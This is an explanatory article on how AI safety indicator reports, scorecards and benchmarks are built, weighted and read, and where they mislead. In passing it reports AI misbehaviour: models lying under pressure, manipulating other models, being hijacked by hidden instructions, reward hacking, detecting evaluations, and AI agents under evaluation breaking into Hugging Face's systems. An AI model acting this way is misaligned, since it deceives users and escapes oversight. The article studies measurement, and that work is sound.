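# How summary indicator reports shape what counts as AI safety progress

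## What are summary indicator reports, and which ones cover AI safety?

A summary indicator report is a regular publication that condenses many measurements into a few headline numbers, grades, ranks or charts for readers who will not check the underlying data. Perhaps the best-known example is the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business ranking, which ordered countries by how much their rules helped or hindered companies. Since 2017, universities, nonprofits and governments have published similar reports about artificial intelligence. Several now cover AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control.

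These reports exist because nobody can observe progress in AI safety directly. In a safer year, some harms don't happen and the chance of an unprecedented disaster falls, but nobody can count either. The reports therefore use facts that can be counted as proxies for safety. For example, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) reports 362 documented AI incidents, up from 233 in 2024. The increase could mean that AI became more dangerous, that more people used it, or that observers recorded more of what went wrong.

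Policymakers still want summaries because they need some basis for their decisions. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act early, but may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

### Terms

An indicator is a measurable fact that stands for something nobody can measure directly. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) uses 100 indicators to score how much the developers of foundation models disclose. Foundation models are the large general-purpose models on which other products run. One indicator is whether the developer discloses the size of its model. The answer is yes or no, and two people who check it ought to agree. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), gives each indicator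 a name, a short definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a sufficient disclosure.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. The MASK benchmark, for example, tests how easily a user can pressure a model into deliberately giving false answers. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by their scores on one or more benchmarks, and a dashboard is a page that shows several such displays together. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, from late 2025, introduced a dashboard with separate leaderboards for text ability, visual ability and risk, along with trackers of the industry's progress towards milestones such as full self-driving.

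The risk leaderboard is also a composite index, a single score that combines several indicators under a weighting rule. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US nonprofit, runs six benchmarks of hazardous behaviour, including MASK, and averages the results into a score from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the best risk score, 33.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led both ability leaderboards but came ninth on risk.

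A scorecard grades companies or countries on their practices, whereas a leaderboard ranks models. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of seven experts gives letter grades to nine AI developers. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) scores the governments of 135 countries and jurisdictions out of 100 on how they govern AI.

Publishers use the word "index" loosely. Stanford's AI Index is a book of charts with no overall score, while the Future of Life Institute's index is a set of grades. Reports also use one another's results. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) included results from the CAIS benchmarks, two Stanford benchmarks and TrustLLM among its indicators, so a weakness in any of those tests could affect a company's grade.

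### The main reports

The table lists six reports with their latest full editions as of early December 2026.

| Report | Maker | First edition | Latest edition | What it rates | Form of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Index | Stanford HAI | 2017 | April 2026 (ninth) | Nothing; it describes the whole field, with one chapter of nine on responsible AI | Charts and 15 headline takeaways |
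| International AI Safety Report | Bengio and colleagues, with a UK government secretariat | January 2025 | February 2026 (second) | Nothing; it reviews evidence on general-purpose AI | Written synthesis without scores |
| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute | November 2024 | July 2026 (fourth) | Nine companies | Letter grades, overall and in six domains |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Wan and colleagues, at Stanford and other universities | October 2023 | December 2025 (third) | 13 companies | Score out of 100 |
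| AI Dashboard | Center for AI Safety | Late 2025 | Web page without numbered editions | AI models | Average scores and ranks |
| Global Index on Responsible AI | Adams and colleagues, Global Center on AI Governance | 2024 | 2026 (second) | 135 countries and jurisdictions | Score out of 100 |

"Responsible AI", which appears in two rows, is an umbrella term that takes in safety along with fairness, privacy, transparency and related properties.

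Of the six reports, only the CAIS dashboard consists mainly of tests on models. The transparency index rates disclosure, so a company could in principle score well by fully describing an unsafe practice. Adams and colleagues state that their index does not directly assess AI systems or the conduct of AI companies. Because the reports measure different things, two of them can rate the same company differently and both be right. Anthropic, for instance, earned the highest overall grade from the Future of Life Institute in July 2026, but seven months earlier Wan and colleagues had placed it in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36 out of 100.

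The reports are also not fully independent of one another, although they have six separate makers. Nestor Maslej is an author of the 2026 AI Index and the 2025 transparency index, and a core writer of the *International AI Safety Report*. Such overlap is unsurprising in a small field and probably helps with consistency, but it makes agreement among the reports weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected reports would be.

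### Four choices behind every report

Anyone who makes such a report has to decide what to include and how to measure, weight and present it. The transparency index is a good example because its makers have documented these decisions over three editions.

A report's makers choose which topics and which companies to include. The index covers a model's supply chain, from the data and computing power that go into it to its effects once people use it. For 2025, Wan and colleagues rewrote the indicators and added new ones on how companies acquire data, how people use the models, and monitoring. They contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Hugging Face and Stability AI, which had scored well above the average in 2023, were not among the 13. Midjourney and xAI were included for the first time and tied for last place with 14 points each. When the group of companies changes, the average can move even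 if no company changes anything. Bengio and colleagues also changed the topics in their report, narrowing the second edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, which left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects.

A change in measurement method can move a score just as far. In 2023 the transparency team searched for public information and scored what it found. In 2024 it asked companies to submit reports, which could include previously unpublished information. The average rose from 37 to 58, and Wan and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the new method. In 2025 the average fell to about 41, after a revision that, among other changes, made several indicators harder to satisfy, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The three averages are therefore not directly comparable. Some of the fall did reflect reduced disclosure,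 though. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

Weighting looks avoidable, since a maker can simply add everything up, but adding up is itself a weighting rule. With one point for each indicator, a topic counts for as much as the number of indicators the makers wrote about it. The 2025 transparency index has twelve indicators on acquiring data and three on processing it, so acquisition counts four times as much. The Center for AI Safety takes a plain average of its six benchmarks:

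Risk score = (b₁ + b₂ + b₃ + b₄ + b₅ + b₆) / 6

Here each b is a model's result on one of six benchmarks. One benchmark measures how far a model goes in answering biology questions whose answers could also help someone make a weapon. Another measures overconfidence on hard academic questions. Suppose one model scores 70 on the biology test and 10 on overconfidence, a second scores 10 and 70, and they tie on the other four. Their risk scores are identical, though few biosecurity experts would call the two equally dangerous. By contrast, the reviewers for the Future of Life Institute weight the evidence at their own discretion, and Adams and colleagues subtract a penalty where they find credible evidence that a government has deployed AI systems of unacceptable risk.

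How a report presents its results determines what most readers see. A ranking shows the order of companies but not the gaps between their scores. In the 2025 transparency index, AI21 Labs came third with 66 points, and the seven companies behind it averaged 36. A ranking alone would show AI21 Labs just one place ahead of the next company. Press coverage then leaves out more. The July edition of the AI Safety Index has 37 indicators, but the summary line of AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reported only that Anthropic had scored highest in a "semiannual safety ranking" and that the industry as a whole was failing to deal with existential threats.

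### Measuring safety and steering behaviour

Anyone who relies on these reports faces two questions: whether they measure safety, and whether they influence what companies, researchers and governments do. A report could change how companies behave even if it measures safety poorly, and it could also be accurate but have no effect. Psychologists, sociologists and economists had each studied part of this problem before anyone graded an AI company, and three of their ideas recur throughout the debate.

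Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the thing it is named after. The classic account is *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955). It traces the term to an American Psychological Association committee that worked from 1950 to 1954 on what test-makers should investigate before publishing a test, and it calls construct validity the "chief innovation" of the committee's report. Nobody can measure anxiety directly to check an anxiety test, so researchers have to collect indirect evidence, such as whether the scores relate to other measures in the way a theory of anxiety predicts. AI safety benchmarks also need indirect evidence. The overconfidence benchmark on the CAIS dashboard compares a model's stated confidence with its actual accuracy. Even if it measures that gap very well, someone would still have to show that the gap indicates how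 dangerous the model is.

Reactivity is the tendency of people and organisations to change their behaviour because someone is measuring them. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder developed the idea in a study of the *U.S. News & World Report* law school rankings. According to ScienceGuide's *Hoe werken internationale rankings nu echt?*, they identified two mechanisms. The first is the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which applicants and employers act on a small difference in rank as if it were real, and so make it real. The second is commensuration, the conversion of different qualities into a single number, which leads people to compare schools they had thought of as different in kind. Espeland and Sauder (2009) report in *rating the rankings* that most educators criticise the rankings' methods but cannot ignore how a change in rank affects application numbers.

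Some makers of AI reports aim for reactivity. Wan and colleagues want their index to encourage developers to be more transparent. The Future of Life Institute lists steps each company could take to raise its future score "with relatively modest effort".

Goodhart's law is that an observed statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (original wording, repeated in Goodhart 2006). In *Problems of Monetary Management*, a paper that dates from 1975, Goodhart (1984) examined the troubled results of a new approach to managing the money supply that the British monetary authorities had adopted in 1971. The more familiar version of the law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is not Goodhart's. The essay *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* credits it to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose *‘Improving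 ratings’* (1997) dealt with the auditing of British universities.

*goodhart as epistemologist* argues that Goodhart was making a technical point and was not objecting to targets in general; he later advised on the 1989 New Zealand law that began modern inflation targeting. On this narrower reading, a score that tracked safety before companies had a reason to raise it might still track safety afterwards, but someone has to check whether it does.

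Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which the link between a measure and its goal can fail. The simplest, which they call regressional, requires no bad behaviour. Suppose the measure is M = G + noise, where G is the goal. Selecting the highest M then selects partly for high G and partly for lucky noise. If G and the noise are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, a model that scores 20 points above average on M is expected to be only 10 points above average on G. Only an exact measure avoids this problem. In the extremal case, selection pushes scores into a range where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. In the causal case, an intervention raises the measure without affecting the goal, as when a teacher alters pupils' grades but the pupils learn nothing more.

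In the adversarial case, someone with different goals knows the measure and works to influence it. AI companies can do this because they know the public benchmarks in advance and have commercial reasons to look safe. Test questions can also end up in a model's training data by accident, which inflates its score. Outsiders can seldom tell whether this has happened. Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate its models.

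## How do the annual reports decide what to include?

Stanford's AI Index and the *International AI Safety Report* describe the state of AI without grading anyone, so what they include matters more than how they weight it. The AI Index mostly compiles data that other organisations have already collected, so it can only chart topics that have a data source. The Safety Report assesses what the research supports. It can cover dangers that nobody has measured, but readers have to trust the writers' judgement about which ones deserve the space.

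The Safety Report has a separate section on loss of control over AI systems, but the AI Index does not include it among its 14 dimensions of responsible AI. In 2026, the AI Index added environmental sustainability to its dimensions, while the Safety Report dropped environmental impact.

### The AI Index's dimensions and the data behind them

The 14 dimensions open Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), the third chapter of the AI Index. The authors arrange them in three layers:

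- **What AI systems should achieve:** validity and reliability, privacy, data stewardship, fairness, transparency, explainability, human autonomy, environmental sustainability and factuality.
- **How people manage the risks:** security, safety and robustness.
- **Who answers for the results:** accountability and liability, and human oversight, which includes a person's ability to challenge a decision that an AI system helped to make.

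Safety in the narrow sense is one of 14 dimensions. The definitions refer to official documents such as the OECD's AI principles and the US government's AI Risk Management Framework, and their idea of safety is close to an engineer's. The example given is an industrial control system that switches to manual control when its readings go out of bounds.

The framework is much broader than the data. Stanford HAI defines privacy as the protection of people's confidentiality, anonymity, consent and control over their data throughout the life of an AI system. But the two maps in the chapter's privacy section give information about governments. One shows countries' data protection scores from the first edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI, whose researchers finished their survey in February 2024, and the other shows which countries have data protection laws. A country could have an excellent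 law while chatbots there leaked personal data. Environmental sustainability and human oversight, both new dimensions this year, have no section of their own in the chapter.

Stanford HAI acknowledges that the standardised data needed to track progress over time in fairness, privacy and explainability "does not exist". It still includes these dimensions, so readers can at least see where the gaps are.

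Depending on other people's data also makes trends hard to interpret. The chapter includes the company Vectara's leaderboard of how often models introduce false information when summarising documents. The top models had rates of 1.3% to 2.9% in the previous year's edition and 1.8% to 5.4% in this one. Vectara's list now contains different models, so the higher rates don't necessarily mean that quality declined. A second benchmark in the chapter, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, gives "hallucination rates" of 22% to 94%, because it asks difficult knowledge questions and rewards models that decline to answer when unsure. Stanford HAI warns that the two scales are not comparable. A reader who sees only one of the charts could think that the problem is nearly solved or that it is out of control.

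The choice of denominator also affects how much progress a report shows. The report counted 1,521 papers on responsible AI at six conferences in 2025, 19% more than in 2024. At the four general conferences among the six, however, such papers made up about 8% of the total, roughly the same share as in 2019, because AI research as a whole also grew.

### Why most of the safety table is empty

The chapter's best-known finding comes from two tables showing which benchmark results developers report for seven leading models. The table of capability benchmarks is mostly filled in, but most cells are empty in the table of nine safety and responsible AI benchmarks. According to Stanford HAI, only Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 has results on more than two of the nine. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.2 has a result on StrongREJECT, which tests whether a model keeps refusing harmful requests when users try to trick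 it.

The table would look the same whether developers did not disclose their safety results or published plenty of results on tests that the Stanford team did not list. One way to check is to read the documents that developers publish alongside their models, known as system cards or model cards.

Grok 4.1 is one of the seven models, and xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives results on three of the nine listed benchmarks. This contradicts the chapter's claim that only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) covers the same three benchmarks. It also gives results on nine tests that outside organisations designed but that are not on the Stanford list. The table below compares some of the results, and a higher figure is worse on every row.

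| Test | What the figure measures | On the AI Index's list? | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology part | Correct answers to questions on knowledge that could help make weapons | Yes | 87% | 91% |
| Cybench | Hacking challenges completed without guidance | Yes | 39% | 53% |
| MakeMeSay | Games in which the model manipulates another model into saying a codeword | Yes | 0% | 8% |
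| AgentHarm | Explicitly malicious tasks that the model helps with | No | 14% | 30% |
| AgentDojo | Successful attacks using instructions hidden in material the model reads | No | 5% | 33% |
| MASK | Lies under pressure | No | 49% | 27% |

(The Grok 4.1 figures are for the version that reasons before it answers, and the Grok 4.20 figures are for a single agent.)

Some of the most worrying changes are on tests outside the nine benchmarks that the AI Index lists, so anyone who follows only those nine would miss them. Grok 4.20 helped with malicious tasks about twice as often as Grok 4.1, and hidden instructions hijacked it more than six times as often. Part of the difference may come from how xAI ran the tests. It tested Grok 4.1 with the standing instructions it uses in its products but does not state whether it did so for Grok 4.20, and it modified MASK for the later card.

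Safety tests and capability tests also overlap more than the two tables suggest. Stanford HAI lists Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, as a capability benchmark. xAI uses the same questions to measure overconfidence and reports the result under "loss of control risk".

Companies organise their testing under different headings. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), for Claude Opus 4.1, has sections on child safety, prompt injection and reward hacking (exploiting a loophole in a task to score well). OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) has sections on disallowed content, jailbreaks and harmful tasks. Tests also go out of date. Stanford HAI lists nine benchmarks and gives dates for seven, one from 2021 and six from 2024. The cyber capabilities section of xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* is divided between two tests, CyberGym and HackerBench, and neither is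 on Stanford HAI's list.

At least for xAI, the table is weak evidence that developers withhold their safety results. It better supports the narrower point Stanford HAI makes in the text beside it, that companies rarely publish results on a common set of tests that outsiders can compare. Stanford HAI writes that empty cells do not necessarily mean companies ignore responsible AI, since companies run internal evaluations and have people try to break their models. The chapter's headline finding leaves out this caveat and describes reporting as "sparse".

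xAI's own documents show why a common set would help. The company's November 2025 card gives the older Grok 4 a score of 60% on a virology test, while the April 2026 card gives the same model 55%. The November card also corrects an error in earlier cards, whose refusal results came only from prompts in English although the test covers six languages. And the April card prints no figures for earlier models beside the AgentHarm and AgentDojo results, so a reader has to find the older card to notice the change. A company that picks its own tests and comparisons can disclose a great deal and still leave outsiders unable to tell whether its models are getting safer.

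Comparison is difficult partly because, as Stanford HAI points out, a fairness measure designed for a hiring tool may make no sense for a medical one. That excuse doesn't cover refusals of harmful requests, which are much easier to compare and which outsiders can test without waiting for companies to disclose anything. The chapter includes results from one such benchmark, AILuminate, on which several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" ratings in normal use and every model did worse under deliberate attack.

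### What the incident counts measure

The AI Index's other prominent safety indicator is the number of reported incidents, which rose 55% to 362 in 2025. The figures come from the AI Incident Database, an open collection of documented cases in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Human editors check whether each submission meets a threshold for AI involvement.

At least four things determine the total, and a simplified formula shows how they combine:

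Incidents recorded = U × h × p × e

Here U is how much people use AI, h is the number of harmful events per unit of use, p is the share of those events that someone reports publicly, and e is the share of reports that the editors find, check and accept. Most readers want to know h. Suppose, for illustration, that use grew by 30% and the press became 20% more likely to report a failure. The count would then rise by 56% (1.3 × 1.2 = 1.56), almost exactly the actual increase, even though AI had become no more harmful per use. Nobody has measured the real growth rates, but use is certainly growing. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did.

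The editors check cases by hand, which is slow, so their capacity affects what gets included. Stanford HAI notes that the database favours English-language media and highly visible cases, and that its totals, including those for past years, keep changing. The rise from 2024 to 2025 could therefore look different in next year's edition.

A count also ignores severity. The chapter describes three cases from 2025: Grok praised Hitler in posts on X, fraudsters used deepfake videos of a Chinese actor to convince fans that they were in a relationship with him, and scammers set up a wave of fake websites for a bankrupt fabric retailer. If each case counts as one incident, a few offensive posts add as much to the total as a fraud with many victims, and a catastrophe would add no more.

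The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects incidents from news in many languages. It recorded 435 in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. Its six-month average was 326 a month, roughly eleven times the database's rate. The gap is so large that neither total can be taken as the number of times AI caused harm.

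Stanford HAI finds it somewhat reassuring that both sources show a sharp increase. The agreement makes it less likely that the increase only reflects the database's editors working faster in 2025, because the OECD's system doesn't depend on them. But it doesn't show whether the increase comes from more harm, more use or more press interest, because the OECD's entries all start as news stories and the database also relies heavily on journalists.

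A survey that the AI Index ran with the consultancy McKinsey does not rely on press reports. The share of organisations that reported an AI incident was 8% in both years, but among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. The survey covers only businesses' own experience and excludes China, so it would miss most of the harm that scammers do to private individuals. It is still useful evidence that the 55% rise does not describe every kind of incident. A better indicator would divide incidents by some measure of use and sort them by severity, but that would require usage data, which AI companies mostly keep private.

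### How experts write the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* began with a request from the governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it and has final responsibility for it. More than 30 people write it, under two lead writers and several chapter leads. Subject experts comment on early drafts, and then three groups review a combined draft:

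- an advisory panel whose members come from over 30 countries and international organisations, including the EU, the OECD and the UN
- senior researchers, among them Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the economist Daron Acemoglu
- about 30 civil society organisations and 18 companies

The report makes no policy recommendations. Its reviewers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose products it assesses, but no reviewer has a veto. The advisory panel gives only technical feedback, and the writers incorporate comments "where appropriate". The published list of countries with a nominee on the panel includes China but not the United States, although many of the writers work at American universities.

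This process lets Bengio and colleagues cover risks for which there is little to count. They conclude, for instance, that reliable safety testing before release has become harder because models more often detect when they are being tested. The AI Index's benchmark table has no place for that finding, which is a reason to be careful with the scores it does include. One weakness of the process is that readers can't easily check why a team of experts gave one risk seven pages and another none, whereas anyone can check an incident count against the database.

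### The narrower scope of the 2026 edition

Bengio and colleagues call the frontier risks they kept "emerging risks". A footnote gives bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of the dropped subjects, so the full list is probably longer. *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio's summary of the 2024 interim edition, lists the systemic risks as the labour market, the "AI divide" between countries, market concentration, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. In the 2026 edition, the chapter on systemic risks has two sections, on the labour market and human autonomy. The AI divide and market concentration no longer have sections of their own.

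In the foreword, Bengio says the decision to narrow the report followed extensive consultation, and he gives two reasons for it. One is that frontier risks are highly uncertain, so careful analysis of them is especially valuable. The other is that a narrower report complements other efforts, including the UN's new scientific panel on AI.

Uncertainty is a reasonable criterion for inclusion, since a policymaker can find many good studies of biased hiring software and few of loss of control, but the 2026 edition does not apply it consistently. It keeps a section on scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, even though it calls the occurrence of these harms well documented, and it drops the environmental effects of AI, which are still poorly measured. The summit's declaration better supports the narrower focus because it singled out safety risks at the frontier. But it also mentioned human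 rights, fairness and privacy, so it would have supported a broader report as well.

The other reason holds only if the UN panel covers the dropped subjects. The panel, which Bengio now co-chairs, had not published an assessment when the 2026 edition came out in February.

### Whether the UN panel has covered the dropped subjects

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, published its first report in July. The report is preliminary, and the panel says it concentrates on some of the most pressing opportunities and risks. The report covers, in varying depth, three of the four subjects named in the Safety Report's footnote.

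Privacy appears mainly as a human rights issue. The Panel finds that AI has made it possible to monitor whole populations, and that AI developers' demand for data is a "formidable challenge" to the right to privacy. It also warns about the sensitive information people reveal to AI companions.

The report notes that discrimination by AI systems often affects children, women and racial minorities. Its most concrete evidence is that machine translation has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. This evidence is arguably more useful than the AI Index's maps of anti-discrimination measures, because it describes how AI systems affect people.

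The Panel gives less attention to the environment. It lists growing use of energy and water, greenhouse gas emissions, pressure on critical minerals, and electronic waste, and adds that these effects fall disproportionately on the global South. It doesn't estimate how large any of them are. Later, it says it can't yet draw confident conclusions about the environment because there is no standard way to measure and report these effects across the life of an AI system.

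The Panel mentions copyright only in passing. It says that legal clarity about copyrighted training data helps countries attract investment, and it asks how copyright law, among other frameworks, can adapt to AI. It reports no findings on whether AI developers infringe copyright or what that costs authors and artists.

The UN report does not discuss autonomous weapons because the General Assembly's resolution limits the Panel to non-military matters.

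Much of the rest of the report covers the same ground as the Safety Report, including cyberattacks, AI agents and loss of control. The Panel's first thematic brief, announced in September in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), does too. It examines how AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It would have been odd for the Panel to ignore that incident, but as a result both bodies have now written at length about loss of control, and neither has examined AI's environmental effects in any depth this year.

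This may change. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI plans a brief on AI and the environment but has not given a date. Its next annual report will inform a UN meeting in May 2027, according to the web page for its *Preliminary Report*. The Panel does not name copyright among the topics for future briefs. For now, the most recent assessment from either group to treat copyright as a subject in its own right is the first edition of the Safety Report, from January 2025.

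## How does a scorecard turn evidence into a grade?

The AI Index and the *International AI Safety Report* leave readers to judge how well companies are doing. The makers of a scorecard have to make that judgement themselves, so they must decide what good practice looks like, how much each part of it matters and what to do when evidence is missing. These decisions are unusually easy to see in the AI Safety Index, because the Future of Life Institute publishes its reviewers' evidence sheets along with the grades. Outsiders can retrace most of the steps from evidence to grade in the Summer 2026 edition.

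The Future of Life Institute argues that competition may reward profits over safety, so it grades companies to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards" through visible, comparable results.

### From evidence to letter grades

The index has 37 indicators in six areas, which the institute calls domains.

| Domain | Indicators | One of them | Share of the total per indicator, if all count equally within the domain |
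|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Whether independent experts test a model before release | 1/36 (2.8%) |
| Current Harms | 9 | How the company responded to major safety incidents | 1/54 (1.9%) |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | Whether the company's safety plan sets measurable risk thresholds | 1/24 (4.2%) |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Whether the company has a credible strategy for controlling far more capable AI | 1/24 (4.2%) |
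| Governance and Accountability | 4 | The quality of the whistleblowing policy | 1/24 (4.2%) |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Whether the company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models | 1/60 (1.7%) |

Staff at the institute collected evidence until June 3, 2026, mainly from public sources such as system cards, research papers, company policies and news reports. They also emailed the nine companies a survey, including 16 questions on whistleblowing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. For the Safety Frameworks domain, the institute used indicators and evidence from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' safety plans, but had its own reviewers do the scoring.

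The staff then put the evidence into a grading sheet for each domain. One Risk Assessment indicator is whether a company pays outsiders to find safety flaws in its models. The sheet records that Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a single technique that reliably gets past a model's safeguards. OpenAI offered $25,000 for one that worked on all five of its biological risk questions. xAI's scheme explicitly excludes model behaviour and AI safety, and the staff found no public scheme at DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba or Mistral.

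Reviewers read all the evidence for a domain and give each company one letter grade, without scoring this indicator or any other separately. Each company therefore gets only six grades from 37 indicators, and nobody outside the panel knows how much a given indicator contributed to any of them. The institute's summary of the evidence is not always reliable either. In it, the institute credits Meta with bug bounties that "cover catastrophic risk factors", but the sheet describes a scheme for privacy and security flaws only.

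Each sheet also explains what the letters mean. For Risk Assessment, an A requires state-of-the-art evaluations and "no serious harm potential", and an F means no credible assessment and uncontrolled serious harm. These standards are absolute, so all nine companies could pass or all nine could fail. But the scale combines how well a company looks for dangers with how dangerous its models are. Meta reported that its Muse Spark model, before safeguards, met the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological threats. If the scale is read literally, a company whose excellent tests uncovered a serious danger could not get an A, which is odd because the domain is about the quality of testing.

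The seven reviewers are volunteers, including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The institute chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), the institute looked for the first edition's reviewers mainly in academia rather than industry to avoid such conflicts.

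Reviewers can be independent of the companies and still have views on what the indicators cover. One reviewer, David Krueger, initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk, and the Information Sharing sheet lists the Anthropic executives who signed it. Another, Sneha Revanur, leads a group that campaigns for AI regulation, and one of the indicators covers how companies engage with proposed safety laws. It would be hard to find experts on AI risk who have no opinions about it, and neither case shows that a grade is wrong. Still, a panel more sceptical of extreme risks would probably have graded differently. Reviewers grade only the domains they know well, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot check how much such views affect the results.

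### What the averages do to the grades

The institute converts letters to numbers on the scale that American universities use. An A is worth 4.0, an A- 3.7, a B+ 3.3 and so on, down to 0.7 for a D- and 0 for an F. It then averages twice:

Domain score = average of the reviewers' grades for that domain

Overall score = (sum of the six domain scores) / 6

| Company | Risk | Harms | Frameworks | Existential | Governance | Information | Overall |
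|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.47 (F) |
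| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.33 (F) |

Overall scores recalculated from the letter grades come out too low, because the reviewers' averages usually fall between two letters and the institute rounds them down. Anthropic's letters give (2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 6 = 2.55, but its published score is 2.66. Z.ai's letters average 0.57, but its published score is 0.88.

Rounding down is legitimate, but two of the edition's most quotable findings depend on it: no company scored above a C+, and three companies failed. If the institute had rounded to the nearest grade, Anthropic would have a B- and only Mistral would have failed. The institute also seems to have had trouble applying the grade boundaries consistently, since OpenAI's 2.28 is a C in the scorecard and a C+ in the text of the results section.

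A small difference of opinion can decide a borderline grade. Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04. Each domain is a sixth of the total, so an extra 0.24 in one domain would have been enough. If four reviewers graded that domain, one of them could have made up the difference by grading Anthropic a full letter higher.

The overall score averages six domains equally, so an indicator tends to count for less when its domain has more of them. Existential Safety has four indicators and Information Sharing has ten. If reviewers weighted the indicators within each domain evenly, one on existential safety would count for 1/6 × 1/4 = 1/24 of the overall score, 2.5 times as much as one on information sharing (1/6 × 1/10 = 1/60). This year the institute added two indicators to Current Harms, on major incidents and military use. With even weighting, that reduces the weight of each older indicator in the domain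 from 1/42 to 1/54.

Reviewers don't have to weight evenly, so these fractions are only a baseline. But reviewers cannot change each domain's one-sixth share, and readers with different views of AI risk will disagree about how much each domain should count. The institute includes existential safety because it considers planning for existential risks urgent and because leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address such planning. A reader who finds these risks too speculative to grade could drop the domain, which would put Anthropic's average over the other five between 2.85 and 2.93, a B-.

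A reader who thinks existential safety matters most would have the opposite complaint, that Anthropic's B+ for sharing information offsets its D+ for existential safety. An alternative is to grade each company by its weakest domain. Anthropic and OpenAI would then lead with a D+, Google DeepMind would get a D, and the other six would fail.

Removing Current Harms would probably move xAI from seventh place to fifth. Calculated from the letter grades, its average over the remaining five domains is 0.54, ahead of Alibaba's 0.48 and Z.ai's 0.34. The move is not certain because the institute's report gives only letters for the domains, and an F covers every average from 0 to just under 0.7. xAI would pass both companies if its Current Harms average was below about 0.3, but neither if it was close to 0.7.

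Other parts of the ranking are much more stable. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta stay in the same four places when any single domain is removed, and this holds for any unrounded scores consistent with the published ones. The index is therefore better evidence of which group a company belongs to than of its exact place. According to The American Bazaar, Sabina Nong, an AI safety investigator at the institute, similarly described the previous edition's results as "two clusters of companies".

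### How much the reviewers' judgement matters

Current Harms has the most numerical evidence of any domain, since four of its nine indicators are sets of benchmark results. Benchmarks cannot explain why Google DeepMind got a C and xAI an F, even though the Future of Life Institute calls benchmark performance the domain's "clearest dividing line". According to the grading sheets, the two companies had identical averages on three of the four sets (0.87 on HELM Safety, 0.77 on AIR-Bench and 0.57 on TrustLLM). On the fourth, the risk score from the Center for AI Safety, xAI did better. Meta had no results on any of the four and still received a D-.

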